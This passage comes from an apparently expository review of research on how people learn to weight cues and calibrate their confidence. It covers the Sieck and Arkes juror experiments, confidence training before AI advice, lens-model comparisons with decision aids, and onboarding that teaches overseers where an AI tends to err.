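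The meta-analysis's case for task information therefore depends on the regressions, which mostly compare it with outcome feedback. Of the 131 environments with data on G × Rs, 92 had outcome feedback and only ten had no feedback. A rough check supports this reading. The gain with task information was 0.18 larger than with outcome feedback, and the starting level was 0.18 lower. In the regressions, each point of lower starting level predicted between 0.29 and 0.57 points of extra gain, so the difference in starting levels would account for 0.05 to 0.10 of the 0.18 difference in gain. The remaining 0.08 to 0.13 is almost exactly what the regressions attribute to task information. The same calculation against no feedback leaves between −0.01 and 0.03. This doesn't show that task information is better than simple practice, though ten environments are too few to rule that out.

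The categories also overlap. The table's four rows and the four environments with other types of feedback add up to 150, but there were only 131 environments. The excess is 19, which is the number of environments with task information. The counts for achievement follow the same pattern, which suggests that Karelaia and Hogarth counted every environment with task information under another heading as well. If so, the row for task information may mostly describe combinations of feedback, and the meta-analysis can't show whether task information is enough by itself. The baseball experiment can, because one group received only task information.

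In the 1992 baseball experiment, Balzer and colleagues found that task information worked no better when people also received cue-use feedback, and they did not give any group outcome feedback. These results are hard to reconcile with how Karelaia and Hogarth cite the experiment, as part of the evidence that task information works better when combined with cue-use or outcome feedback. Youmans and Stone's experiment better supports the claim about cue-use feedback.

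Another problem is that task information predicted gains in G × Rs but not in achievement, the outcome an organisation wants from its overseers. The two results are compatible, because in a task of average predictability an extra 0.08 to 0.12 in G × Rs would raise achievement by only 0.06 to 0.09, and the regressions for achievement, with 98 environments, could easily miss an effect of that size. But the positive result rests on fewer cases, since only 19 environments with task information had data on G × Rs, compared with 33 for achievement.

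The meta-analysis also uses group averages, because few of the original papers reported results for individuals. An average gain of 0.10 could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that half the group improved by 0.30 while the other half got worse by 0.10, and an organisation would want to know which. Many of the environments came from the same papers, so they are not independent evidence. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge both problems and treat their significance tests as rough guides.

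All these figures come from the 2007 working paper. The article that Karelaia and Hogarth published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2008 covers a somewhat different set of studies (249 environments from 86 papers, instead of 259 from 78), so its detailed figures may differ. Its main conclusion about learning is still that information about the task is the most effective form of feedback.

Later work has not settled the question. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analysed lens model studies again but excluded any with feedback or opportunities to learn because, they argue, real-life decision makers rarely receive such feedback. They also point out that earlier meta-analyses did not correct for measurement error. Random error in a measure weakens its correlations with other measures. If the error were equally large before and after training, it would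 make real gains in achievement look smaller but would not create false ones.

The randomised experiments provide stronger evidence than the meta-analysis. In the baseball experiment, students who received task information outperformed students who had the same practice without feedback, including on achievement and accuracy. The meta-analysis is useful mainly for showing that outcome feedback has a poor record across many tasks and suggesting when people learn most.

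### Overlapping cues and cues that people find themselves

Many of an overseer's cues overlap. For example, questions about well-known subjects may also tend to have answers with a cited source and high stated confidence. Wrong weights lower G less when cues overlap. The weights of the overseer at the reference desk gave a G of 0.60 with uncorrelated cues. The same weights would give a G of 0.88 if every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.5, because an overseer who gave too much weight to the source would often be responding to the type of question as well.

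Karelaia and Hogarth nevertheless found that people matched the task less well when the cues overlapped, even after allowing for the number of cues. The opportunity to learn seems to make up for this. In tasks with a lot of overlap, G × Rs averaged 0.83 where people could learn over several blocks of trials and 0.46 where they could not. In tasks with no overlap, the averages were 0.73 and 0.72. These comparisons are between different studies, and each high-overlap group included only about a dozen environments. In a preliminary analysis, task information also seemed more likely to help when cues overlapped. Most laboratory studies used cues with no overlap, so they may underestimate how much task information would help overseers.

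People also seem to learn more when they have to work out the cue values themselves. In 13 such environments, G × Rs rose by 0.47, compared with 0.17 when the experimenter supplied the values. The first group started at 0.08 and the second at 0.56, so much of the difference may reflect how much room each had to improve. But an overseer who reads free text is closer to the first group, because they have to decide whether an explanation sounds evasive before they can give evasiveness a weight.

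Equal weights were the easiest for people to use. Achievement averaged 0.66 in tasks where every cue deserved the same weight, but 0.51 where each cue deserved more weight than all the less important ones put together. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people approach a task with simple expectations, which equal weighting suits. Equal weighting is also often a good default. At the reference desk, an overseer who gave all three cues the same weight would have a G of 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the overseer who gave citations too much weight. Even rough task information, such as "a citation is no better a sign than the other two", could therefore help a lot.

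### When feedback makes performance worse

Research on feedback in general makes it less surprising that outcome and cue-use feedback often fail to help. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects from studies with 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person who received feedback would do better than about 66% of those who did not. But feedback made performance worse in more than a third of the cases.

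Chance alone would not produce so many negative results. Each effect was based on an average of 39 observations. If every study had compared two equal groups totaling 39 people, and feedback had always had a true effect of 0.41, only about one result in ten would have been negative. Kluger and DeNisi likewise concluded that sampling error could not explain the pattern. The difference between positive and negative feedback could not explain it either, so telling people only about their successes would not solve the problem.

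Kluger and DeNisi explain their results by proposing that feedback changes what people attend to. They distinguish three levels of attention: the details of the task, the motivation to do it well, and concerns about oneself. At the reference desk, "A cited source deserves less weight than the type of question" would direct attention to the details of the task, "You are five points below this month's target" to motivation, and "You are one of our weakest reviewers" to the self. Their results suggest that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task toward the self. They add that its effect also depends on the task, in ways that researchers did not yet understand well.

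This theory fits the success of task information, which concerns only the task. It is less helpful for explaining why cue-use feedback failed in the baseball experiments. That feedback is about the person, but a list of weights hardly threatens anyone's self-image. A simpler explanation is that cue-use feedback doesn't show people the right weights. The theory's warning about attention to the self applies more clearly to confidence feedback, which shows people that they are right less often than they believe. Yet confidence feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides in Stone and Opel's experiment, so attention to the self need not do harm.

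## The juror experiments: feedback on one's own overconfidence

Stone and Opel's graph made people less overconfident, but their participants had no better judge to consult. Overconfidence may do more damage when a better judge is available, as one is for many overseers, because people who overrate their own judgment see little reason to consult anything else. Doctors have ignored useful aids. In a study published in 1987, Corey and Merenstein tested a formula that helped emergency doctors recognise acute heart disease. Once its use became optional, doctors in the same emergency room applied it to only 2.8% of patients.

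*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports three experiments on whether feedback can reduce overconfidence and so make people use decision aids more. Professionals may instead neglect these aids because they feel that a formula threatens their pride, or that using one is cold and dehumanising. If so, people would go on ignoring the aids even after learning how often they were wrong.

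### The task and the equation

Participants played a new attorney whose boss was testing how well they could read jurors. For each prospective juror, they predicted whether the person supported letting terminally ill patients end their own lives, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that the prediction was right. The "jurors" were real respondents to the 1993 General Social Survey. Participants saw five cues about each juror: age, political party, alcohol use, attendance at religious services and opinion of premarital sex.

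In most conditions, participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction and how likely it was to be right. Sieck and Arkes had fitted the equation to 286 respondents, and it classified 77% of them correctly. On the 184 new respondents used as cases in the experiments, it was right 74% of the time. Participants knew the 77% figure and that the equation might do slightly worse on new people. Using only the best single cue, opinion of premarital sex, would have given 70% accuracy, and predicting "yes" for everyone would have given 60%.

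### Right answers did not reduce overconfidence

Earlier research gave some reason to expect that telling people the right answers would help. In a 1987 study of bridge players, Keren found that experts, who learn the result of every hand, judged their chances of making a contract extremely well, while less experienced players were overconfident. But Sieck had argued in his own earlier work that right answers would not help, because people judge a case by the first few similar ones that come to mind, so their confidence rests on only a few cases however many they have seen.

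In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then, after a short break, 60 more. Half of them saw the right answer after each of the first 120 cases, and nobody saw any in the last 60. About half of each group could open the equation throughout. These are the results for the last 60 cases:

| Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equation, no feedback | 76% | 61% | 15 points |
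| No equation, right answers | 75% | 62% | 13 points |
| Equation, no feedback | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| Equation, right answers | 76% | 65% | 11 points |

Telling students the right answers had no reliable effect on any of these measures. Among students who could open the equation, those who had received feedback did so on 30% of trials and the others on 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the equation raised accuracy, but every group would have done better by following the best single cue. The two groups without the equation had Brier scores of 0.265 and 0.258, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

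Afterwards, students with access to the equation estimated how often they had been right when their answer differed from the equation's. Those without feedback said 61% and those with feedback said 49%, but the true figure was about 25% in both groups. Seeing the right answers had therefore taught people something about their record, but had not lowered the confidence they stated in each case. Sieck and Arkes suggest that someone looking at a single juror, say a devout man who never drinks, has a compelling theory about him, and that knowing one's overall record does little to counter it.

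The cost of overruling the equation is easy to calculate:

Accuracy lost = q × (1 − 2b)

Here *q* is the share of cases in which the person's final answer differs from the equation's, and *b* is the share of those cases in which the person is right. When students had access to the equation, *q* was 0.20. If *b* was 0.25, they lost 10 points of accuracy, close to the actual gap between their 65% and the equation's 74%.

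### A graph that people ignored

The students in the first experiment took part for course credit, so they might not have cared. For the second, Sieck and Arkes paid 148 students and university employees $10 each. Everyone could open the equation and saw the right answers for the first 120 cases.

About half of the participants received confidence feedback before the 60 test cases. A bar graph compared their average confidence with their percentage correct, first for all 120 cases, then for those in which they had agreed with the equation, and then for those in which they had disagreed. They had to say whether each graph showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration. The last graph included their percentage correct when they disagreed with the equation, which students in the first experiment had badly misjudged. Yet the feedback had no reliable effect on confidence, accuracy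 or use of the equation.

A much simpler intervention did increase use of the equation. Three times during the first 120 cases, some participants had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. Among people who saw no graphs, those who were asked this question opened the equation 39% of the time in the test, against 29% for the others. Among people who saw graphs, the figures were 48% and 26%. Those who were asked were no less overconfident, however. Sieck and Arkes think familiarity may explain the increased use, because the question led people to open the equation often during the first 120 cases, when doing so was optional. The question also slightly improved how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, though they may have done this by using the probabilities that the equation displayed.

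### Making people work with their own results

In the third experiment, 75 students judged 60 jurors without being given the right answers or the equation. About half then saw a single graph of their average confidence and accuracy. This time they had to answer questions about it from memory: how confident they had been on average, how often they had been right, whether they were overconfident, and in which direction and by how much they should adjust. They could go back to the graph, but the program did not let them continue until every answer was correct. Everyone then judged the test cases, with the equation available for the first time.

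| In the test cases | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Mean confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

The two groups were equally confident, so the feedback group was less overconfident only because it was right more often. Sieck and Arkes had expected this, even though people in the feedback group had been told to lower their confidence. If people trust their own judgment less, they open the equation more often, and the equation showed an average confidence of about 75%. Seeing those numbers could raise people's stated confidence again, and by then they were rating answers that were partly based on the equation.

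A separate check without the equation supports the first step of this explanation. Students who received the feedback had a mean confidence of 71.1%, compared with 74.6% for those who did not, and both groups were right about 57% of the time. The feedback alone seems to have made people less sure without making them better at the task. But the evidence is thin, because the check involved only 54 people and the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the expected direction. The students who received the feedback were still overconfident by more than 13 points.

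The feedback also did not correct students' beliefs about the cases in which they had overruled the equation. Looking back on those cases in the main experiment, both groups thought they had been right more often than not, and both overestimated their success by about 35 points. The feedback did not help them tell which of their answers were wrong, either. In both groups, average confidence was only five points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Accuracy rose because people relied more on the equation, which was more accurate than they were, and with this equation they could have gained still more by following it every time.

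Sieck and Arkes think this feedback worked because the questions made people process their results more deeply. But the experiments also differed in when people got the feedback. In the second experiment, people worked through 120 cases with the equation before they saw the graphs, which was long enough to get used to ignoring it. In the third, they were given the equation just after learning how overconfident they were. Organisations that want the same effect might therefore do better to give the feedback before introducing the AI, though nobody has tested the order separately in this task.

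### What one round of intensive feedback can do

The failure of the first graph surprised Sieck and Arkes because more intensive training had worked before. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and gave the probability that each answer was right. They received comprehensive feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Confidence feedback improved their calibration in a single step, between the second and third sessions, while telling them only the right answers had very little effect.

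Such sudden gains look more like learning a correction than acquiring a skill. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people can partly sense which of their answers are right, but give that feeling the wrong number. Feedback could teach someone to call a feeling "80%" instead of "95%". This account fits general-knowledge questions better than the juror task. In the juror task, people had little sense of which answers were right, so changing the numbers they gave could not have made their confidence ratings much more useful.

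A learned correction may also fail on new material. Someone who learns on hard questions to subtract 15 points from their confidence will be too cautious on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that the benefit of their training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. An overseer who moves from factual questions to computer code, or whose AI receives a major update, may need the feedback again.

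There is also a theoretical objection to judging people by their calibration when they cannot see outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that such people can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an overseer thinks a new AI's accuracy is equally likely to be 60% or 90%. The overseer can then reasonably give each answer a 75% chance of being right. After several hundred answers, the share that are right will be close to 60% or 90%, so the overseer will look about 15 points overconfident or underconfident without having reasoned badly. Showing the overseer the right answers solves this particular problem quickly. By a simple calculation, 20 checked answers would reveal the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

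### Confidence feedback before AI advice

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence feedback with people who then received advice from an AI. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI, which displayed its confidence, was right in 15 of the 20 test cases: nine of the ten where its confidence was high and six of the ten where it was low.

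People trained on 20 practice cases. After each one, they saw the right answer and a label, which was "over-confident" if they had been confident and wrong, "under-confident" if unsure and right, and "match" otherwise. A summary then compared their average confidence with their accuracy, overall and at five levels of confidence.

In a comparison without AI, 241 people each received this training, thought of reasons they might be wrong, bet on their answers, or did none of these. All three methods improved accuracy, but only the training and thinking of reasons improved calibration. Thinking of reasons was the most mentally demanding. The group that used no method had the worst calibration, but its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than the training and reasons groups rated theirs.

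In the main experiment, 57 people received the training and 60 did not. Everyone gave an answer and a confidence level, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The trained group was better calibrated and more accurate, both before and after the advice. When their answer differed from the AI's, trained people were more likely than untrained people to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence. They made fewer errors when the AI was right, but not significantly fewer when it was wrong.

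These results are weaker evidence about reliance than they seem. Ma and colleagues measured under-reliance as the share of wrong final answers among cases where the AI was right, so anyone who improves at the task will seem to under-rely less. A stricter measure, accuracy in the cases where people had initially disagreed with the AI, did not differ significantly between the groups. The training also included 20 practice cases with right answers, which the other group skipped, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of confidence feedback from that of practice. In Sieck and Arkes's second experiment, by contrast, everyone had the same practice and the same right answers, and adding the graphs did not help.

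The labels after each case also have a flaw. Well-calibrated people who perform exactly like the AI might say 60% in ten cases and 90% in the other ten, and they would be right six times at 60% and nine times at 90%. The screen would still label them under-confident six times and over-confident once. In a noisy task, such labels can lead people to adjust their confidence in response to chance. The summary at the end avoids this problem because it compares averages.

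In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) used the same kind of training and got less encouraging results. In their first study, 116 of 128 people were overconfident by more than five points. In the second, 159 people completed the training and then judged 20 new cases. One group had no AI, another received advice after giving a first answer, and a third received a form of help that depended on their training results.

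| Group | Accuracy in training | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| Advice after a first answer | 62.9% | 70.3% |
| Help adapted to the person | 60.7% | 67.1% |

People who worked without AI did not become more accurate or better calibrated: 42 of the 53 were overconfident during training and 44 were afterwards. People who received the AI's advice after giving a first answer improved, but mostly by agreeing with it. Among the 49 people in this second group who had been overconfident in training, final answers matched the AI's in 89% of cases where it was right and 86% of cases where it was wrong. They could hardly tell good advice from bad, and would have scored 75% by accepting all of it.

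The advice also made people's confidence better calibrated. Their average calibration error, measured using absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.163 before they saw the advice to 0.088 afterwards. But people may have just adopted the AI's well-calibrated numbers. Cau and Spano cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after the AI was gone. A low calibration error after advice is therefore weak evidence that overseers know their own limits.

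Everyone in Cau and Spano's second study received the training, so it cannot show whether untrained people would have followed even more bad advice, but it does cast doubt on whether the training makes people better at the task. The choice of cases may explain part of the difference from the earlier study, in which trained people were right 78% of the time before they saw any advice. About three quarters of the people in the underlying dataset earned $50,000 or less, and Ma and colleagues tried to preserve the distribution of the data, so people may have learned from the practice cases that "less" is usually a good guess. Cau and Spano chose equal numbers of high and low earners, so guessing "less" would not have helped.

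### When the overseer is the better judge

Confidence feedback does not show people whether the AI is right more often than they are. In the juror experiments, unaided students were right about 61% of the time and the equation 74%, so almost anything that led students to consult the equation was likely to help. In Ma and colleagues' study, the trained participants were already slightly more accurate than the AI, at 78% against 75%, and their final answers were not significantly better than their first ones.

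Lower confidence can do harm when the overseer knows more than the AI. Suppose a specialist in local history at the reference desk reviews 200 of the AI's answers, 150 of them right. She rejects 40, of which 30 are wrong. She is right in 85% of her decisions, whereas she would be right in 75% if she forwarded everything. She believes she is right 95% of the time, so she is overconfident by ten points, as much as the students who received no feedback in the third juror experiment. If seeing a graph of her overconfidence makes her forward half of the answers she would have rejected, chosen more or less at random, readers will receive 15 more false answers and only five more true ones.

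Following whichever side is more confident does not avoid the problem, even when both are well calibrated. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, trained people made fewer errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but more when its confidence was misleading, as when it was unsure of a right answer. Such cases are unavoidable, because a well-calibrated AI that reports 60% confidence must be right 60% of the time. If confidence above 75% counts as high, seven of the 20 test cases were misleading.

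Sieck and Arkes suggest that it may be more practical to raise people's confidence in the equation than to lower their confidence in themselves, for example by having them write about why the equation is useful. That advice also assumes that the equation is the better judge. Comparing the two accuracies would test this assumption, but the most relevant figure is *b*, the share of disagreements in which the overseer is right. Overruling the AI improves accuracy on average if *b* is above one half and lowers it if *b* is below one half. The specialist's *b* is 0.75 and the students' was about 0.25. By the formula used earlier for checked answers, about 30 checked disagreements would distinguish either figure from one half. An overseer who disagrees with the AI in one case out of five would need to review about 150 cases to get that many. But the last graph in the second juror experiment showed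 people *b*, and they went on overruling the equation as before.

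## The aircraft identification experiment: showing how a decision aid uses its cues

A record of how often people are right when they overrule an aid, like the one in the second juror experiment, shows whether the person or the aid is usually the better judge, but not why they disagree. An overseer who also knew how the aid weights its cues could perhaps work out which cases it gets wrong.

In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, Seong and Bisantz (2008) had participants identify aircraft with help from an automated aid that combined several measurements into one simple estimate. They varied the quality of the aid and whether participants received "meta-information" (lens model feedback about the aid) along with its advice.

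The aid's quality affected both performance and trust. Participants with the meta-information performed significantly better than those without it, and they could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely. This matters because operators may lose trust in an aid that malfunctions and then ignore it.

The improvement in performance is the more important result, because trust could become better matched if people just followed a poor aid less often, without distinguishing its good estimates from its bad ones.

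### The lens model with three parties

The usual lens model compares a person's judgments with the truth. The n-system lens model adds a decision aid's judgments of the same cases, so researchers can compare any two of the three. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003) used it in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* to reanalyse a study of aircraft collision detection. They measured how displays affected people's judgments and how closely those judgments matched the judgments of several algorithms that an automated system might use. An alarm whose judgments differ greatly from its users' will often go off when they see no danger.

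To compare a person with an aid, the aid's judgments take the place of the truth in the lens model equation:

agreement = G·Ra·Rs + C·√(1 − Ra²)·√(1 − Rs²)

G is now the match between the aid's weighting of the cues and the person's. Ra is the aid's consistency and Rs is the person's. A program that applies fixed weights has an Ra of 1, so the second term of the equation is 0 and agreement is G × Rs.

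Suppose the reference desk installs a second program that rates the AI's answers using the same three cues as the overseer. It gives the source 60% of the weight, stated confidence 30% and question type 10%. The right weights, in the same order, are still 15%, 25% and 60%. The overseer has had no training, and so still uses weights of 50%, 35% and 15%, with a consistency of 0.75.

| Comparison | Match between weightings (G) | Correlation between judgments |
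|---|---|---|
| Program and truth | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Overseer and truth | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Overseer and program | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The overseer can compare the program with the truth to learn how good it is and whether its errors come from its weights. Comparing the overseer with the truth is ordinary match feedback. Comparing the overseer with the program helps explain their disagreements. In this example their weights are almost the same, so they disagree mainly because the overseer is inconsistent. But their agreement doesn't indicate that either is right, because both overrate citations. An overseer who took the program's agreement as independent confirmation would be badly misled.

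### Weights or quality?

The meta-information could have helped because people learned how good the aid was, or because they learned how it used the cues. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a book chapter on the same framework, describes giving one judge information about both the policy and the performance of another. Seong and Bisantz compared people with and without meta-information, so their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

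Knowing the aid's quality could have been enough to produce both main results. People who learn that an aid is poor can trust it less without knowing its weights. They can also compensate by ignoring it, as long as they can identify the aircraft reasonably well themselves.

At the reference desk, knowing how accurate the program is would help the overseer very little. Suppose the overseer learns only that the program's ratings have a correlation of 0.35 with the truth. This is slightly better than the overseer's own 0.32, so the program's ratings deserve some weight. But because the program and the overseer make the same mistake, even the best possible combination of their judgments would have a correlation of only 0.36 with the truth.

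Suppose the overseer sees the program's weights next to the right ones. The program weights citations four times as heavily as it should, and question type only a sixth as heavily. Its ratings will tend to be too high for obscure questions with a cited source and too low for well-known subjects without one. An overseer who switched to the right weights would reach 0.53, even if consistency stayed at 0.75.

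The program's weights alone would not have produced this gain, because an overseer who trusts citations would be reassured to see that the program relies on them too. The overseer improves because the screen also shows the right weights, which are task information, and would improve just as much without the program. This suggests a third explanation for the aircraft experiment. If the meta-information also showed how the measurements related to an aircraft's identity, it may have helped for the same reason that task information helped in the baseball experiments.

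Knowing an aid's weights is more useful in itself when the person and the aid have different evidence. An overseer who knows that the program never reads the text of an answer has good reason to lower the answer's rating because of a suspicious phrase. If the program does read the text, its rating may already reflect the phrase, and lowering it further could count the phrase twice.

A better test would use four groups: one given no information about the aid, one given only its accuracy, one given only its weights, and one given both. It would also need two aids that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. People who know only the accuracy would have no reason to treat the two aids differently, but people who understand the weights should doubt different estimates from each.

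People might also learn how good an aid is from outcome feedback, meaning the right answers, without any special display. In the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2002*, Ben Newell and David Shanks reported a cue-learning experiment in which task information led to better performance than outcome feedback. In a follow-up, they presented the cues and the answer on the same dimension. The difference largely disappeared because people who received only outcome feedback improved. Newell and Shanks thought that a shared dimension lets people see directly whether they were right to rely on a cue. An aid's advice is often on the same dimension as the answer. If the aid labels an aircraft hostile and it turns out to be friendly, the operator can see the error at once but learns little about how much weight altitude deserved.

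### Predicting what the aid will say

An overseer who understands an aid should be able to predict its judgments. Bass and Pritchett (2008), in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, turned this idea into a method for studying how people work with automation. They adapted it from research on how two people learn from and about each other when they judge the same cases. They tried it on a simplified air traffic task in which people predicted conflicts between aircraft.

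The method has three phases. People first learn the task without the automation. In the second phase, for each case, they make a judgment, see the automation's judgment and make a revised one. In the last phase, they make their own judgments and predict the automation's.

The phases measure conflict, which is the disagreement between the person and the automation, and compromise, which is how far the person moves toward the automation's judgment. The last phase measures how well people can predict the automation. *Human-Automated Judgment Learning* (2012), a chapter on the same method, also distinguishes actual similarity, which is how alike the two judges are, from assumed similarity, which is how alike the person thinks they are.

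Bass and Pritchett varied whether the sensors were noisy during training and whether the display included information about the automation's strategy. The strategy information affected both conflict and compromise, so it changed how people used the automation's judgments. But neither measure shows whether people used those judgments well, so a designer would also need to check whether people's revised judgments were closer to the truth.

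People learned from the automation over time, and those who were better at the task were also better at predicting the automation. But they may have predicted it well without understanding its strategy. If an aid is usually right, anyone who is also usually right can predict it fairly well by assuming it will agree with them. Cases where the aid is wrong would be a stricter test of understanding, and they are also the cases an overseer most needs to anticipate.

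In the Brunswik Society's newsletter, Bass reported a trend for people to overestimate how closely their judgments matched the automation's. An overseer who makes this mistake may not think to look for cases where the aid's judgment differs from their own. Bass also found that men did better than women until participants saw the automation's judgments, and then the difference disappeared. Accuracy with an aid can therefore hide differences in skill that would matter if the aid failed.

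Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013), in *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance*, later asked 32 people to estimate the probability of a conflict between aircraft. Both the people and the automation used noisy sensor data. Some participants saw only the automation's judgment, while others also saw its strategy, information about the task environment, or both.

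All participants had higher achievement after seeing the automation's judgments. Those who also received information about how much the cues varied did significantly better than those who saw only the automation's judgment. This gain came from information about the task, which can show people when the automation's data are unreliable. The experiment provides only weak evidence about the strategy display. If each of the four displays had eight participants, a comparison between two displays would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were very large, about one and a half standard deviations.

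Experiments with simulated uninhabited vehicles give more support to explaining the aid's reasoning. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people used automated advice more accurately when the system showed more of the basis for it. The paper also found that information about the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Some earlier studies had found that such information helped, but their participants also had a second task, and people who are too busy to check advice may depend more on a confidence rating. Confidence in a single recommendation is also different from an aid's overall accuracy, so we can't tell from these results which part of the meta-information helped in the aircraft experiment.

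In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the extra information with and without a recommendation. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although they had predicted that it would help more without one. More information also made people faster and raised their trust, but higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

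### How people judge an AI system from cues

In these experiments, researchers chose what people would see about the aid. People judging a real AI system may also go by its interface, the company's logo or a colleague's opinion. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) uses the lens model to explain how people judge a system from such cues. Its Trustworthiness Assessment Model distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, from the trustworthiness a person perceives.

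The model has four conditions for an accurate assessment, which come from a 1995 theory of how people judge each other's personalities:

- **Relevance:** the cue has to be related to the system's actual trustworthiness. A humanlike manner can raise trust, but developers could give it to any system, good or bad.
- **Availability:** the person needs access to the cue. The quality of the training data may be relevant, but users often can't find out about it.
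- **Detection:** the person has to notice the cue, which may sit behind a link that few people see.
- **Utilization:** the person has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight.

Actual trustworthiness also depends on the person's standards. A novice who wants a system that outperforms them might reasonably accept 85% accuracy, while an expert might require 95%. So even if an organisation gives all its overseers the same accuracy figure, they should not necessarily all rely on the system equally.

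The model implies that different errors need different remedies. Feedback about weights can improve utilization, but it can't help overseers who have no access to a relevant cue or never notice it. Schlicker and colleagues also point out that someone can use all the available cues properly and still be wrong about a system. They suggest teaching people to interpret accuracy statistics and training them with examples of errors, so they learn which cues are present when a system fails.

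The model gives less reason for confidence in outcome feedback alone. Schlicker and colleagues cite research showing that people give a system's early errors more weight than later ones. Laypeople also seem to give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale test results. An overseer who sees two errors on the first day might therefore distrust a good system for some time. Yet Schlicker and colleagues presume that daily use lets people quickly adjust how they weight cues, although they allow that habit could make people less attentive. The cue-learning experiments make quick adjustment seem unlikely when outcomes are noisy and cues are weak.

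The model also includes cues that people pass on, such as test results, certificates and recommendations. These can go out of date, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving some of them, including performance figures, an expiry date. Meta-information about an aid would need one too, since an update could change the aid's weights while the overseer's screen still showed the old ones.

Schlicker and colleagues present no data and say that each concept in the model still needs empirical evaluation. The studies they cite support particular links, such as the effect of early errors, but not the model as a whole. The aircraft experiment fits the model, because meta-information makes a relevant cue available, but it also fits almost any theory in which useful information helps.

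Testing the model would also require a different kind of experiment, because the lens model equation uses correlations across many cases, and a system has only one level of actual trustworthiness for one person and one task at any given time. Researchers would have to ask people to judge many systems of known quality, or treat each output of one system as a separate case. They could then remove a relevant cue for one group, hide it behind a link for a second, and leave it visible for two more, teaching only one of those two how much weight the cue deserves.

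## Onboarding experiments: teaching people where an AI errs

The aid in the aircraft experiment combined a few measurements, so a weight could describe how it used each one. A language model or an image classifier has no short list of weights to display, but developers can test it on cases with known answers to find where it tends to err. At the reference desk, the resulting lesson might be "The AI gets nine in ten questions about well-known subjects right, but only six in ten about obscure ones." Such a lesson is the nearest modern counterpart of task information, the kind of feedback with the best record in the older experiments.

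Researchers call this kind of training onboarding. It usually combines lessons about the AI with practice cases and their correct answers, so an improvement may come from either the lessons or the practice.

### Which error patterns people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built an assembly-line game to study how people learn where an AI fails (*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*). Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin that was right 80% of the time. The researchers assigned defects at random, so the only thing players could learn was which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

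Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Someone who accepted everything would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as someone who always pressed the button. A player who knew that Marvin failed only on blue squares could accept his advice on the other 80 objects in every hundred and earn $3.20.

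Players did learn such rules from outcomes, although people had learned very little from outcomes in noisy cue-learning tasks. Marvin's errors were easier to learn because they followed a rule. Bansal and colleagues report that people learned more easily when the rule involved fewer features and when Marvin's errors were not random. A related paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), calls these two properties parsimony and stochasticity, and adds a third, dimensionality, which is the number of features in the task. More features mean more possible rules. If every feature has two values, three features allow 12 rules of the "blue and square" type, while six allow 60.

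People who understand when an AI fails can work around the failure as well as reject bad advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had planted failures in the AIs. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. Similarly, an overseer who knows that an AI fails on questions with several parts could ask about each part separately.

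Few real AI systems err so consistently. If an AI gets 40% of obscure questions wrong, the pattern is simple to state but inconsistent, and an overseer might need hundreds of checked answers to notice it. Onboarding can spare overseers that work if someone else has already checked the answers.

### Nine chosen examples

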